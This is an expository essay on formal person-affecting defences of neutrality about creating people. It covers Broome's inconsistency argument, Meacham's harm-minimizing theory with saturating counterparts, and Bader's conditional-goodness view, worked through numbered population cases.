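# Formal person-affecting defences of neutrality about creating people

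## The intuition of neutrality and the argument that it is inconsistent

The intuition of neutrality is the view that adding a person with a good life to the world makes the world, in itself, neither better nor worse. It belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that studies choices affecting who will exist and how many people there will be. Jan Narveson gave the intuition its best-known statement in a 1973 article: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Philosophers call theories built around this remark person-affecting views because the theories judge a choice by what it does to particular people rather than by how much happiness results.

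The Oxford philosopher John Broome finds the intuition of neutrality attractive but has argued since the 1990s that it has no coherent form as a claim about goodness. Others have still tried to build a consistent theory around it. In Christopher Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* (2012), the right choice is the one that does the least harm. Ralf Bader holds that a person's well-being has value only on condition that the person exists.

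The intuition has a large, often unstated influence on practical judgements. Safer roads save lives, and many of the people saved go on to have children, whose descendants will together enjoy far more well-being than the survivors themselves. Yet Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, knew of no economist who had counted those descendants when valuing road safety. He argued that scarce resources cannot explain the omission, because existing people use up resources too, and societies spend heavily on keeping them alive.

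### Outcomes and reasons

Narveson's slogan has two readings. The evaluative reading is that a world with an extra happy person is neither better nor worse than the same world without her. The other reading is about what we ought to do. Thornley (2024), in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, states it as the principle that, other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would enjoy good lives. The second reading can be true even if the first is false, since a couple might be able to make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by declining.

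In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), Narveson answered a common objection to utilitarianism, the theory that morality is about promoting happiness. The objection is that utilitarians have a duty to have as many children as they can, provided the children would be happy. Narveson replied that a utilitarian has a moral reason to act only where the act would change how happy some person is. He imagined a king telling the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to rise, because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the country. The average does go up, but no Fervian is any happier. A happy baby raises the average in the same way, but the baby is not happier than it was before, because it did not exist.

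He added that parents break a duty to make each person as happy as possible only if someone is less happy than he might have been, and that if a couple stay childless, there is no such person. A couple who knowingly have a miserable child do break a duty, because there is then someone they have inflicted misery on.

Not everyone finds this persuasive. As Thornley notes, future lives could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make present lives valuable, so indifference to them seems odd, but declining to create someone seems to have no victim. Broome, in *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, points out that many people who feel the intuition also think human extinction would be dreadful. These views conflict because extinction is just an extreme fall in population.

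### Broome's three outcomes

The argument against the evaluative reading uses some notation. A well-being level is a number representing how good a person's whole life is for them. A life is worth living if its level is above zero and worth not living if its level is below zero. Ω means that a person does not exist in an outcome, which is different from existing at level zero.

Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child. Everyone else, the couple included, fares equally well whatever they decide.

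| Case 1 | Everyone else | The possible child |
|---|---|---|
| A | the same in all three | Ω |
| B | the same in all three | 5 |
| C | the same in all three | 10 |

Suppose also that "neutral" means "equally good". B and C each differ from A only by one added good life, so each is exactly as good as A, and B is therefore exactly as good as C. But B and C contain the same people, the child does better in C, and nobody does worse, so C is plainly better than B. The intuition therefore leads to a contradiction. Broome's half of Broome and Morton's *The Value of a Person* (1994) has the same argument with levels 1 and 2, which works equally well because only the order of the numbers matters.

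The argument assumes that more than one level of well-being is neutral. If adding a person were neutral only at level 5 and an improvement at level 10, no contradiction would arise. Broome concludes that at most one level can be neutral. This gives up the intuition, which covers ordinary good lives in general, not just those at a single level.

The judgement that C is better than B rests on the principle of personal good, as Rabinowicz (2009), following Broome, calls it in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*. According to this principle, if two outcomes have the same population, and one is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, then that outcome is better. It is hard to reject this principle while holding that making people happy matters.

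Transitivity is more open to dispute. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between a first thing and a second and between the second and a third, it also holds between the first and the third. Larry Temkin has argued that betterness need not be transitive, because different criteria may be relevant to different comparisons. For instance, the child's well-being matters when we compare B with C, but not when we compare either with A. Broome answers that "better than" is the comparative of a property, goodness, and that the comparative of any property is transitive. "To the left of" is not transitive among people sitting round a table, but this is not a counterexample, because "to the left of" is not the comparative of a property.

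He also has an example that Temkin's explanation does not cover. In the first of three outcomes, only Ann and Bill exist, Ann with well-being of 1 and Bill with 3. In the second, only Ann exists, at 2. In the third, only Ann and Carol exist, Ann at 3 and Carol at 1. If added good lives make no difference to value, each step from one outcome to the next is an improvement, because Ann is the only person who exists both before and after it, and she gains. But the first and third outcomes differ only in who is at 1 and who is at 3, so they must be equally good. A change of criterion cannot explain the conflict, because Ann's well-being was the criterion at both steps.

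The argument also assumes that how B compares with A does not depend on whether C is available. It compares A with B, then A with C, and combines the results into a single ranking, which is legitimate only if this assumption holds.

### Two ways of escape

One can avoid the inconsistency by keeping a fixed, transitive ranking and denying that neutral means equally good. Two things are incomparable (Broome's word is "incommensurate") if neither is better and they are not equally good. The standard example is Sartre's student, torn between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. If A is incomparable with both B and C, C can still be better than B, because "neither better nor worse than" is not transitive. Adam Morton, in his paper of the 1994 pair, held that there is then no formal problem in treating the creation of people as morally indifferent.

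Broome accepts that this sort of neutrality is consistent but doubts that it is well motivated. The student's options realise very different values, patriotism and love of family, whereas B just seems to contain more of the same kind of value as A. Rabinowicz answers with a general account of value on which one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it. He argues that for some pairs more than one preference is permissible, and then neither item is better and they are not equally good. An explanation along these lines would have to show that a person may reasonably prefer either the world with the child or the world without her. Broome's more serious objection is that this sort of neutrality is "greedy", because an added neutral life can cancel out the badness of a harm done to someone else.

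The other way out gives up the fixed ranking and asks directly what the couple may do. Most people who share the intuition would, Broome thinks, give these answers in Case 1:

| Options available | Permissible choices |
|---|---|
| A and B | either |
| A and C | either |
| B and C | only C |
| A, B and C | A or C |

The couple may stay childless, but if they have the child, they must do their best for her. In the last row, they may not choose B, but if C were unavailable, they could choose either A or B. This is called menu dependence, where adding or removing a third option changes whether one option is permissible when another is available.

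Menu dependence conflicts with what decision theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Meacham restates part of this requirement in terms of permission. If two options are both permissible in one situation, then in every situation that contains them both, either both are permissible or neither is. The requirement is appealing because it is hard to see how an option that nobody takes could bear on the merits of two others. A defender of menu dependence can reply that C is relevant here because, when the couple could give this same child a life at 10, a life at 5 gives her less than she could have had, which is not true when the only alternative is not creating her.

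The two escapes are similar in practice. Someone who ranks C above B, and treats A as incomparable with both, will naturally permit any option that is not worse than another available one. That rule yields exactly the table above, so permissibility depends on the menu here too. But on the incomparability view, B stands in the same relation to A on every menu, and C only adds an option better than B, whereas the other view has no menu-independent ranking of outcomes on which to base permissions.

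Broome concludes that the intuition fails as a claim about goodness but may survive as a claim about moral responsibility. Such a claim can consist of a list of permissions without contradiction, but, as he had already said in 1994, it needs an explanation of why people should follow the list if they are not choosing the better outcome each time.

### The puzzles a theory has to meet

The first test is the procreation asymmetry, which McMahan (1981) called "the Asymmetry" in *Problems of Population Theory*. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, formulates it as the claim that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. On this view, a couple have a reason not to have a child whose welfare would be −5, but no matching reason to have one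 whose welfare would be 5 (Case 2).

The two halves are hard to reconcile. Many defenders of neutrality accept non-comparativism, the view that existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, nor equally good. This explains why the child at 5 gains nothing by being born. But it also seems to imply that the child at −5 loses nothing, a difficulty McMahan pressed against Narveson.

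The non-identity problem arises when a choice determines who will exist. Derek Parfit's example is a girl who has a child at 14 when she could have waited and given a different child a much better start. In Meacham's version (Case 3), the child she has now has a welfare level of 5, the child she would have later would have 10, and her own level is 10 either way. Having the child now seems wrong, though it is worse for nobody. Policies raise the same problem on a larger scale. McMahan explains that any major social policy changes when people conceive, so after several generations there may be no one alive who would have existed without it. If the policy has left these people badly off, they cannot complain that another policy would have been better for them.

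Case 3 divides person-affecting views into two camps. Narrow views permit the girl to create the child at 5; wide views require her, if she has a child at all, to have the one at 10. According to Thornley, a growing number of philosophers, among them David Heyd, Melinda Roberts and David Boonin, accept the narrow verdict, while Caspar Hare, Meacham, Frick and the later Parfit constructed wide views to avoid it. (McMahan's "narrow" and "broad" mark a different distinction, about whether an act can be worse for people when nobody exists to complain of it.)

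Anyone who responds to these troubles by simply adding up well-being faces the repugnant conclusion. As Parfit (2016) words it in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, compared with many people who all have a very high quality of life, there is some much larger number whose existence would be better, though their lives were barely worth living. On this view, 1,001 people at 1 are better than ten people at 100, whose total is 1,000 (Case 4).

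The mere-addition paradox leads to a similar conclusion in small steps. It compares three outcomes: ten people at 10; ten people at 10 with ten more at 5; and twenty people at 9 (Case 5). The second outcome seems at least as good as the first, since it only adds good lives. The third seems better than the second, because it has the same number of people, a higher total and no inequality. Yet the first seems at least as good as the third. These three judgements cannot all be true if the ranking is transitive, and the same steps lead to the repugnant conclusion when populations are larger and levels are lower.

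In the passage from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that Meacham takes as his challenge, Parfit asked for a theory of beneficence that would solve the non-identity problem, avoid the repugnant conclusion, avoid what he called the absurd conclusion, and solve the mere-addition paradox. The absurd conclusion, as Meacham describes it, is that it can matter morally whether the same number of people, at the same levels of well-being, live all at once or one after another. Parfit reported that he had failed to find a theory that met all four requirements.

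A defender of neutrality also needs a theory that secures both halves of the asymmetry, gives believable answers on every menu in Case 1, and leaves at least one option permissible in every choice. There are proofs that some demands of this kind cannot all be met. *Reasons and Persons* started a search for a theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion, and *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* sums up the result: no theory can avoid that conclusion, or still worse ones, without violating some other condition that nearly everyone finds compelling. Holders of narrow views already give up one condition, Parfit's demand that a theory condemn the girl's choice in Case 3.

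## Meacham: minimizing harm between matched people

Meacham tries to meet all four of Parfit's demands with a view on which an option is wrong only if it harms someone. The view combines a rule about harm with an unusual way of matching people in one outcome with people in another.

### The harm-minimizing rule

Suppose an agent has a finite number of options and knows what each would lead to. A person's peak well-being is the highest level she has in any available outcome, with non-existence counted as zero. An option harms her by the amount her well-being under it falls below her peak. The harm of the whole option is the sum of these shortfalls:

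harm of X = the sum, over everyone who exists in X, of (peak well-being − well-being in X)

An option is permissible if and only if no other available option does less harm.

If the same people exist whatever the agent does, the rule agrees with utilitarianism. Suppose two people could have either 10 each or 15 and 0. Their peaks are 15 and 10, so the equal outcome does 5 units of harm and the unequal one does 10. The rule therefore requires the equal outcome, which also has the higher total well-being. The two views agree in all such cases because the sum of the peaks is fixed, so the option with the least total harm has the most total well-being.

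The two diverge when the population varies, because the sum leaves out people who do not exist. Suppose the options are to create nobody, or to create one person at 5 and another at −5 (Case 6). Creating nobody does no harm. If the agent creates the pair, the person at 5 is at her peak and adds no harm, but the person at −5 has a peak of 0, since she might not have existed, so she adds 5 units of harm. The rule therefore forbids creating the pair, and would still forbid it if the happy person were at 500. This gives both halves of the procreation asymmetry, because an avoidable life below zero adds harm and a life above zero never reduces the total harm.

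The zero assigned to non-existence only helps to fix the peak of someone who exists, and nobody suffers harm in an outcome where she does not exist, so the rule does not treat Ω as a well-being level. It does assume that a miserable person can be worse off than if she had never lived. Broome and Gustaf Arrhenius have argued that claims like this are incoherent. Meacham finds the replies by Josh Parsons, Melinda Roberts and Nils Holtug compelling and does not pursue the issue further.

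The rule also gives the permissions Broome thinks most people would accept in Case 1, where the possible child has Ω, 5 or 10. With all three options available, the harms are 0, 5 and 0, so the couple may have no child or have the child at 10. If the life at 10 is unavailable, having the child at 5 does no harm and becomes permissible.

But the rule fails in Case 3, the 14-year-old girl. The child she would have now would be at 5, which is its peak because its only alternative is not to exist. The child she would have later would also be at its peak. Neither option does any harm, so the rule permits either.

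### Matching people across outcomes

Parfit noticed that people's instinctive objection to the girl's decision is that it will probably be worse for her child. He thought the objection was mistaken, because waiting would produce a different child. Meacham instead asks what would make the objection correct.

His answer draws on David Lewis's counterpart theory, according to which claims about what could have happened to someone are claims about similar individuals in other possible worlds. "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if some counterpart of Bob, someone who resembles him in the relevant respects, is a plumber. For Lewis, the relevant respects shift with the conversation. The two children might be counterparts when people are discussing what would be better for "the child", but not when they are discussing the biology of conception. The girl's choice would then be wrong in one conversation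 and acceptable in another. Meacham wants a stable answer, so he proposes that moral judgements always use what he calls a saturating counterpart relation. It matches the people in each available outcome with people in each of the others, subject to four conditions:

1. **One-to-one.** Nobody has two counterparts in the same outcome, and no two people share a counterpart.
2. **Match before the choice.** Anyone who already exists has a counterpart who is exactly like her in every respect up to the time of the choice. In ordinary cases this is the person herself.
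3. **Saturation.** As many people as possible have counterparts.
4. **Minimization.** No other matching that meets the first three conditions would give the option less harm.

In Case 3, the girl exists before the choice, so her counterpart is herself. That leaves one child in each outcome, and saturation pairs them. The child at 5 then has a peak of 10, so having a child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none. The view therefore requires the girl to wait, which makes it a wide view and so a target of the dilemma in Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*.

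The fourth condition matters when the populations differ in size. Suppose one outcome has a single person at 10, and the other has one person at 10 and another at 5. Only one of the two people in the second outcome can have a counterpart in the first. If it were the person at 5, she would have a peak of 10 and suffer 5 units of harm. Minimizing harm instead matches the two people at 10, so neither option does any harm. The same condition avoids Parfit's absurd conclusion. If equal numbers of people live at the same levels, either all at once or one after another, people at equal levels are matched and neither option does any harm.

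The repugnant conclusion can be tested with a choice between ten people at 100 and any number of different people at 1. Without matching, neither option does any harm, so creating the huge population would be permissible, which most people deny. With matching, ten of the people at 1 fall 99 below their peaks, for a total harm of 990, while choosing the ten at 100 does no harm.

This result does not depend on how many people live at 1, which has a less welcome consequence. The rule also favours ten people at 100 over a billion people at 99, because only ten of the billion are matched, each of them 1 worse off, and the rest make no difference. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, shows that the harm rule gives a similar result even without matching strangers. If Adam could live alone at 10, or at 9 with two more people who are also at 9, the rule requires him to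 live alone. Thomas calls this the hard version of the asymmetry, since creating good lives is impermissible if it makes existing people any worse off. Many theorists find it attractive, though Thomas does not commit to it.

### The mere-addition triple

Case 5 has three outcomes: Ten (ten people at 10), Mixed (ten people at 10 and ten more at 5) and Twenty (twenty people at 9). Suppose that none of these people exists yet.

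| Options available | Harm of Ten | Harm of Mixed | Harm of Twenty | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten and Mixed | 0 | 0 | not available | either |
| Mixed and Twenty | not available | 40 | 10 | only Twenty |
| Ten and Twenty | 0 | not available | 10 | only Ten |
| Ten, Mixed and Twenty | 0 | 40 | 10 | only Ten |

In the choice between Ten and Mixed, the people at 10 in one outcome are counterparts of the people at 10 in the other. The ten people at 5 have no counterparts, so they are at their peak.

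In a choice between Mixed and Twenty, everyone has a counterpart. The ten people at 5 in Mixed have counterparts at 9 in Twenty, so they lose 4 each, or 40 in total. In Twenty, ten people have counterparts at 10 in Mixed, so they lose 1 each, or 10 in total.

In a choice between Ten and Twenty, the same ten people in Twenty again lose 1 each. The other ten have no counterparts in Ten, so they lose nothing. When all three options are available, the harms are 0, 40 and 10.

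The three pairwise verdicts match the judgements behind the mere-addition paradox. So if we read them as a ranking, they also form a cycle, in which Ten is better than itself.

Meacham turns this into a proof about permissibility. His version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives has two parts. First, if two options are both permissible in one situation, then in any other situation where both are available, either both are permissible or neither is. Second, if one option is permissible and another is impermissible in one situation, the impermissible one remains impermissible wherever both are available.

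When all three outcomes are available, Twenty rules out Mixed, because Mixed was impermissible when those two were the only options. Ten and Mixed were both permissible as a pair, so either both are permissible here or neither is, and Ten is ruled out as well. Ten in turn rules out Twenty. No option is then permissible, which contradicts the assumption that some option always is.

The intuitions behind the paradox also allow slightly different verdicts. Someone might think only Mixed is permissible when choosing between Ten and Mixed, or that both options are permissible when choosing between Ten and Twenty. Meacham checks all four combinations of verdicts and derives a contradiction from each.

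Meacham's theory violates the independence principle, but he counts this as a strength. Anyone who wants all three verdicts and holds that some option is always permissible has to give the principle up. He makes a similar reply to the impossibility theorems in population ethics. The theorems assume a ranking of outcomes that does not depend on the menu and that bears on what people ought to do. If obligation depends on harm, and harm depends on the menu, there is no such ranking.

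The proof is sound, and it shows that every theory with those three verdicts must reject the independence principle, as Meacham's does. But it cannot show which of the conflicting claims is false. Someone who is more confident in the independence principle than in the judgement that Ten beats Twenty can use the same proof to reject that judgement.

Meacham could also deny that he violates the principle, using an argument he takes from Roberts. A full description of an outcome could include the options the agent had. "The child lives at 5 and could have had 10" would then be a different outcome from "the child lives at 5 and could not have existed otherwise". No outcome would ever appear in two different sets of options, so no theory could treat an outcome differently depending on the alternatives. But this would make the principle empty, because no theory could violate it. Meacham therefore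 grants his critics the coarser description, which leaves out the agent's options, and relies on the proof.

### Patten's case

James Patten put a case to Meacham in which an agent can create nobody, two people at 5 and 10, or two people at 6 and 9 (Case 7).

The least harmful matching puts 5 with 6 and 10 with 9. If the agent creates the lives at 5 and 10, the person at 5 falls 1 below her peak. If the agent creates the lives at 6 and 9, the person at 9 falls 1 below hers. Each way of creating people does 1 unit of harm and creating nobody does none, so the agent must create nobody. Yet all four lives are good, and either pair would have been permissible if the other had been unavailable.

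Meacham suspects that people who find this strange are relying on the independence principle without noticing it, inferring that both pairs are permissible when all three options are available because each is permissible when the only alternative is creating nobody. He compares a case where the options are to create nobody, a pair at 5 and 10, or a pair at 10 and 20. The rule permits creating nobody or the better-off pair, but forbids creating the worse-off pair, which does 15 units of harm. This seems right, even though creating the worse-off pair would also be permissible if the only alternative were to create nobody.

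The comparison shows that the inference is unreliable. But in his comparison case, an agent who wants to create people can do so without harming anyone, while in Patten's case she cannot. One can find it absurd to forbid creating two people with good lives because a slightly different distribution was possible, without holding any general view about irrelevant alternatives. Thornley makes a similar point about a later theory by Joe Horton in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. Horton defends an awkward verdict by rejecting a principle that would rule it out, and Thornley replies that the intuition against the verdict may be strong enough without the principle.

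A case from Jacob Ross makes the difficulty worse. Adam could live alone at 10, live at 20 with Eve also at 20, or live at −200 with Eve at 100 (Case 8). The middle option seems clearly best, and it is also better under the harm rule than either of the others in a two-option choice. But with all three available, the harms are 10, 80 and 220 respectively, so the rule requires Adam to live alone at 10. The middle option counts as harming Eve by 80 only because the third option is available, and nobody should take that option. Thomas reports that Tatjana Višak, in unpublished work, has pressed this case against Meacham's version of the theory.

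Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, uses Horton's term "backfiring objection" for complaints like Eve's. The only way to satisfy Eve's complaint without harming someone else even more is not to create her, which she would not want.

Another of Campbell's cases has three options: Ella exists alone at −9, Ella and Fred both exist at 1, or Ella exists at −10 and Fred at 1,000. Campbell uses it against Horton and Michael McDermott, whose theories permit the first option. The harm-minimizing rule does worse, because it requires that option. The harms in the three options are 10, 999 and 11 respectively, so the rule leaves Ella at −9 although she and Fred could both have had good lives. It is hard to attribute the sense that this is wrong to a hidden belief in the independence principle, since Ella's life is bad in the required option and good in the second, which the rule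 forbids.

Campbell then proves that any theory which always permits harmless options must either permit choices of this kind or accept one of three other unattractive results. One of these is that agents sometimes have no permissible option.

### Extinction

Michelle Hutchinson has extended Patten's case to the future of humanity. Any future we could bring about has more equal and less equal alternatives. Meacham later gave a simple version of her argument (Case 9), in which everyone alive now fares the same whatever we do, and we can add three people at 1, 2 and 3, three people at 2 each, or nobody. The person at 1 in the unequal future could have had 2, and one of the people at 2 in the equal future could have had 3. Each of these futures involves 1 unit of harm and the empty future involves none, so the rule requires the empty future, even though every possible life is worth living.

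More generally, if existing people are unaffected and creating nobody is an option, creating people is permissible only if everyone in the new population is at her peak. This is very unlikely when there are many possible futures. The interests of existing people would do little to make creating people permissible, because their losses have an upper limit, while the small shortfalls of future people add up as the population grows.

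Meacham questioned whether his matching was to blame. The harm rule gives the same verdict without counterparts if the same three individuals, in the ordinary sense, would exist in both populated futures. One could avoid this verdict by comparing only people who already exist and leaving future people unmatched, but then a couple could permissibly give a child a life barely worth living when they could have given the same child a wonderful life without sacrificing anything. He finds this hard to reconcile with person-affecting intuitions.

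He is right that the harm rule is enough by itself to produce the verdict in his example. But the example holds identities fixed, whereas in real choices about the future, different policies lead to almost entirely different people within a few generations. If people were matched by ordinary identity, most of them would have no better life to compare with their own, and there would be little harm under the rule. Saturation gives nearly all of them counterparts, so the rule's objectionable reasoning applies almost everywhere.

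An older extinction objection, from Richard Sikora and Holtug, relies on bad lives. If humanity continues, some future people will be miserable, and under the asymmetry the happiness of the others cannot make up for this. So it seems that people should stop having children. Meacham thinks other considerations influence our reactions to the case, such as a right to procreate or the value of the species. He adds that deciding against having a child also changes the lives of countless later people, and that there is no reason to expect less harm overall as a result. In a case without these complications, a deity can add two people to a flourishing world, one extremely happy and one whose life is just barely not worth living. Meacham's theory forbids adding them, and he no longer feels that this verdict is wrong.

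Thomas is not convinced that considerations outside the theory can rescue it. They would have to outweigh the harm in perhaps trillions of bad lives, while the good lives, which may be far more numerous, count for nothing.

Extending the view to uncertain outcomes also raises a problem. Meacham suggests measuring harm by a person's expected well-being, so that a small risk of misery need not make having a child wrong. Thomas replies that if non-existence still counts as zero, failing to create a happy person can become a harm. Suppose that in the first option Adam and Eve both certainly exist, each with well-being 10. In the second, Adam has 15, and Eve exists, also at 15, only if a tossed coin lands on its edge. Eve's expected well-being in the second option is almost zero, so it does her nearly 10 units of harm, more than Adam's gain of 5. An exception for people who are certain not to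 exist would not cover Eve, because she has a tiny chance of existing.

### Whether matched strangers are the same person

Person-affecting views get much of their appeal from the idea that every harm is a harm to someone. The harm rule keeps part of this idea, since every unit of harm falls on a person who exists. But with saturating counterparts, the size of the harm can depend on how well off a stranger would have been.

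Meacham offers two ways to understand the matching. On the first, it fixes what "she could have been better off" means in moral contexts, so the child at 5 really could have had 10. Thomas describes a similar, sanguine reading, on which counterparts count as the same person when we make moral judgements. On Meacham's second reading, the matching is a technical device with no bearing on what could have happened to anyone. The theory might then be only "person-affecting-ish". Meacham calls this complaint not unreasonable, but he thinks a view that solves Parfit's problems is interesting whatever we call it.

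The first reading is hard to defend. Unlike Lewis's counterparts, who resemble each other, future people matched by saturation need not have anything in common. Minimization then narrows the possible pairings to those that produce the least harm, so who someone "could have been" depends partly on the harm calculation it is supposed to support.

Thomas discusses an example from David Boonin in which the choice is between creating a horse, with the modest well-being of even a good horse's life, and creating a human with a much better life. If horses matter morally, saturation makes the horse a counterpart of the human, so creating the horse does harm, even though it does not seem wrong. Thomas suggests that a better counterpart relation might match humans only with humans. Meacham allows for extra matching conditions, but one that stopped the horse from being matched with the human would have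 to take priority over saturation.

A more natural reading of "it will be worse for her child", which Meacham mentions in connection with Caspar Hare, is that whoever turns out to be the girl's child will be worse off. In the same way, "the president will be older next time" might be true because someone else will hold the office. On this reading, the objection makes sense even if the two children are different people. Meacham says his theory gives the right verdict on either reading. But if this one is correct, the girl's mistake is having a child who fares worse than another child would have, and the child she actually has loses nothing.

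## Bader: goodness that depends on existence

Ralf Bader also compares children who could never both exist, but he does not claim that the worse-off child loses anything. He ranks outcomes by how good they are for the people in them, and on his theory a world with an extra person is incomparable with the world without her. Incomparability is one known way to avoid the conclusion of Broome's argument, and Bader offers the explanation of it that Broome found missing.

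### Why existing is not better than never existing

Conditional goodness is the idea that a person's well-being has value, and gives reasons, only if the person exists. According to Bader's *The asymmetry*, we have reason to improve the life of someone who will exist whatever we do, but if a person's existence depends on our choice, her happiness gives us no reason to create her. A life that nobody lives has no value at all, not even a value of zero, so a real life cannot have more or less value than it.

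Bader's view relies on non-comparativism, for which he has two arguments. The first is that "better for her" relates two lives a person might have. If she never exists in one option, there is only one life, and a relation between two things cannot hold when one is missing. The second is that value needs something to ground it. A life is good or bad because of what it contains, such as pleasure or pain, and a life that nobody lives contains nothing that could make it good, bad or neutral.

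Rabinowicz denies that anything is missing from the comparison between a person's existing and her not existing. On his view, the comparison is between two states of affairs, and the state of her not existing is an abstract object that exists even if it does not obtain. So if she is alive, everything the comparison needs exists. Calling non-existence better for her means that we ought to prefer it for her sake, which does not require giving her a well-being level in a world without her. This seems natural to say about a life of unrelieved agony, and the agony itself could ground the preference. Bader's arguments are therefore strongest if one already agrees that only lives can be compared.

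Bader argues in *Person-affecting utilitarianism* that goodness favours an option only by making it better than the alternative. If the alternative to existing has no value for a happy person, then the goodness of her life doesn't favour creating her. This responds to the view that existing is good for her, even if it isn't better for her than not existing, and that this is reason enough to create her.

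### Ranking populations

The argument so far concerns what is good for one person. A utilitarian could accept all of it and still hold that creating a happy person makes the world better, though not better for her. Bader rules this out by adding the premise that the goodness of a population consists only in what is good for its members. He rejects impersonal goodness, which would make the world better without being good for anyone. He shares the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's complaint about utilitarians who "deplore the situation where some happiness lacks a person".

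He adds that the ranking must be impartial, meaning that it stays the same if different people live the same lives. To compare two populations of equal size, we can pair each life in one with a life in the other and add up the differences. Take a pair of people at 10 and 5 and another pair at 9 and 9. The first pair gains 1 and loses 4, for a net loss of 3, however we match them. The result always equals the difference between the totals. But if one population is larger, someone in it has no partner, and counting her would mean comparing a life with no life. The ranking is therefore:

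X is at least as good as Y if and only if X and Y contain the same number of people and X has at least as much total well-being as Y.

This relation is transitive. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then all three have the same number of people and X's total is at least as high as Z's, so X is at least as good as Z. In Case 1, the couple's childless outcome is incomparable with both outcomes that include the child, and the child's life at 10 is better than her life at 5, so there is no contradiction.

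| Comparison | People | Totals | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 1, Bill 3 / Ann 2 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 2 | incomparable |
| Ann 1, Bill 3 / Ann 3, Carol 1 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 | equally good |
| Child now / child later (Case 3) | 2 / 2 | 15 / 20 | later is better |
| Ten / Mixed (Case 5) | 10 / 20 | 100 / 150 | incomparable |
| Mixed / Twenty (Case 5) | 20 / 20 | 150 / 180 | Twenty is better |
| Ten / Twenty (Case 5) | 10 / 20 | 100 / 180 | incomparable |

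The theory also avoids the verdicts that were a problem for Meacham's theory in Cases 7 and 9. The pair at 5 and 10 and the pair at 6 and 9 each total 15, so they are equally good, and both are incomparable with creating nobody. The ranking therefore gives no reason against creating either pair.

A drawback of the theory is that Ten is not better than Twenty, and more generally that a small excellent population is never better than a huge mediocre one. The theory denies the repugnant conclusion, but most people also believe that the small population is better.

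The other problem concerns Case 3, where waiting is better, but not better for either child. Bader insists that a judgement can be impartial without being impersonal, and this seems right when the same people exist either way. But in his first argument for non-comparativism, he treats "better for" as a relation between lives of the same person, and the girl's two possible children are different people. To rank their lives, he has to compare how good one life is for one child with how good the other life is for the other child. That comparison may well make sense, but it is not about what is better for anyone.

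### Lives that are better the sooner they end

The ranking treats misery just like happiness. In Case 2, a world with an added child at −5 is incomparable with the world without the child, and would be even at −500. Bader accepts this as a claim about value. To explain why creating such a child is wrong, he adds a condition on actions, which he calls the shortening consistency constraint.

The constraint needs an account of a bad life that does not compare it with non-existence. Bader's simplest case is a life that, whenever it ends, would have been better if it had ended earlier. For example, a life that adds one unit of negative value each year has a value of −80 if it lasts 80 years, −40 if it lasts 40, and −20 if it lasts 20. Someone exists in each version, so we can compare them all. If we keep halving the life, its length approaches zero, and at the limit there is no life.

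Now imagine an agent who could end this life at any moment and who always did so when that would make it better. The argument runs:

1. If she adds the life, it exists at some moment after its starting boundary.
2. For that moment, there is an earlier one at which ending the life would have been better.
3. She would therefore already have ended it.
4. The same reasoning applies to every moment, so the life never exists.

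She cannot both add the life and act on all her reasons to shorten it. The constraint forbids any act whose effects we should prevent entirely if we could. Real parents have no such power, but Bader thinks the conflict still gives them a reason not to create the child.

Good lives do not produce the same conflict. An agent might have reason to make a good life ever longer, but lengthening it would never eliminate it. A reason not to cut short a life someone is already living is not a reason to start that life. Bader gets both halves of the procreation asymmetry because the constraint can rule out an act, but satisfying it does not count in the act's favour.

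The argument depends on assumptions about time. If a life had a first instant, or if there were a shortest possible life, the agent could shorten the life only down to that point and could not remove it entirely. Bader answers that misery takes time and has no minimum length. He also has to assume that everything good or bad in a life shrinks as the life gets shorter, because an evil that was equally bad however briefly someone lived would give no reason to shorten the life.

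A deeper worry concerns the limit of a sequence of ever shorter lives, which is non-existence. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* (2019), Jacob Nebel finds it at least somewhat strange to hold that a miserable person is better off living as little as possible but not better off never living. Kowalczyk, in *Transfinitely Transitive Value* (2021), extends transitivity to infinite sequences and uses it to argue for a conclusion Bader rejects, that adding good lives makes things better and adding bad ones makes them worse. Bader can refuse the extension, since he says only that the shortened lives approach non-existence, not that non-existence is better than any of them. But then he needs to explain why the sequence should guide action when it does not settle which outcome is better.

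Nebel explores a rival view that needs no such constraint. On asymmetric comparativism, a bad life is worse for a person than not existing, while a good life is incomparable with not existing. Nebel models this on conditional desires, such as wanting to scratch your nose if it itches. You should prefer having no itch to having one you cannot scratch, but you need not prefer having an itch and scratching it to having no itch. If the good things in life are conditional in this way, existing without them can be worse than never existing, but existing with them is not better. Frick makes a related move with reasons instead of goods. Nebel's view explains the asymmetry more directly than Bader's does, but it requires comparing existence with non-existence. He sets aside the general objections to such comparisons, so only someone who can answer them can adopt his view.

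### Mixed lives, other people and groups

Some lives start well and become terrible. Suppose a life is worth 20 by age 30, but later suffering brings its final value to −10. An agent who could end it at any moment would do so at age 30, making it a good life, so the original constraint does not forbid creating it.

Bader offers two responses. The coarse-grained response compares each shortened version only with the complete life. A very short version has a value near zero, which is better than −10, so the agent would always cut the life short. Creating the life is then wrong. On the fine-grained response, there is no reason against creating the life, only a reason against continuing it past its peak. This follows more closely from the original argument, but it gives up the ordinary asymmetry, which covers every life that is bad overall. It is also little help to parents who know they will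 be unable to prevent the later suffering.

Other people's interests can change the verdict. The strength of the reason against creating a miserable child depends on how much good it would do to shorten the child's life. If the child's well-being would be −5 but the child would raise its sister's well-being by 10, shortening its life would do more harm than good, and the constraint would no longer forbid creating it. Similarly, we have reason not to create a happy child whose existence would make others suffer enough.

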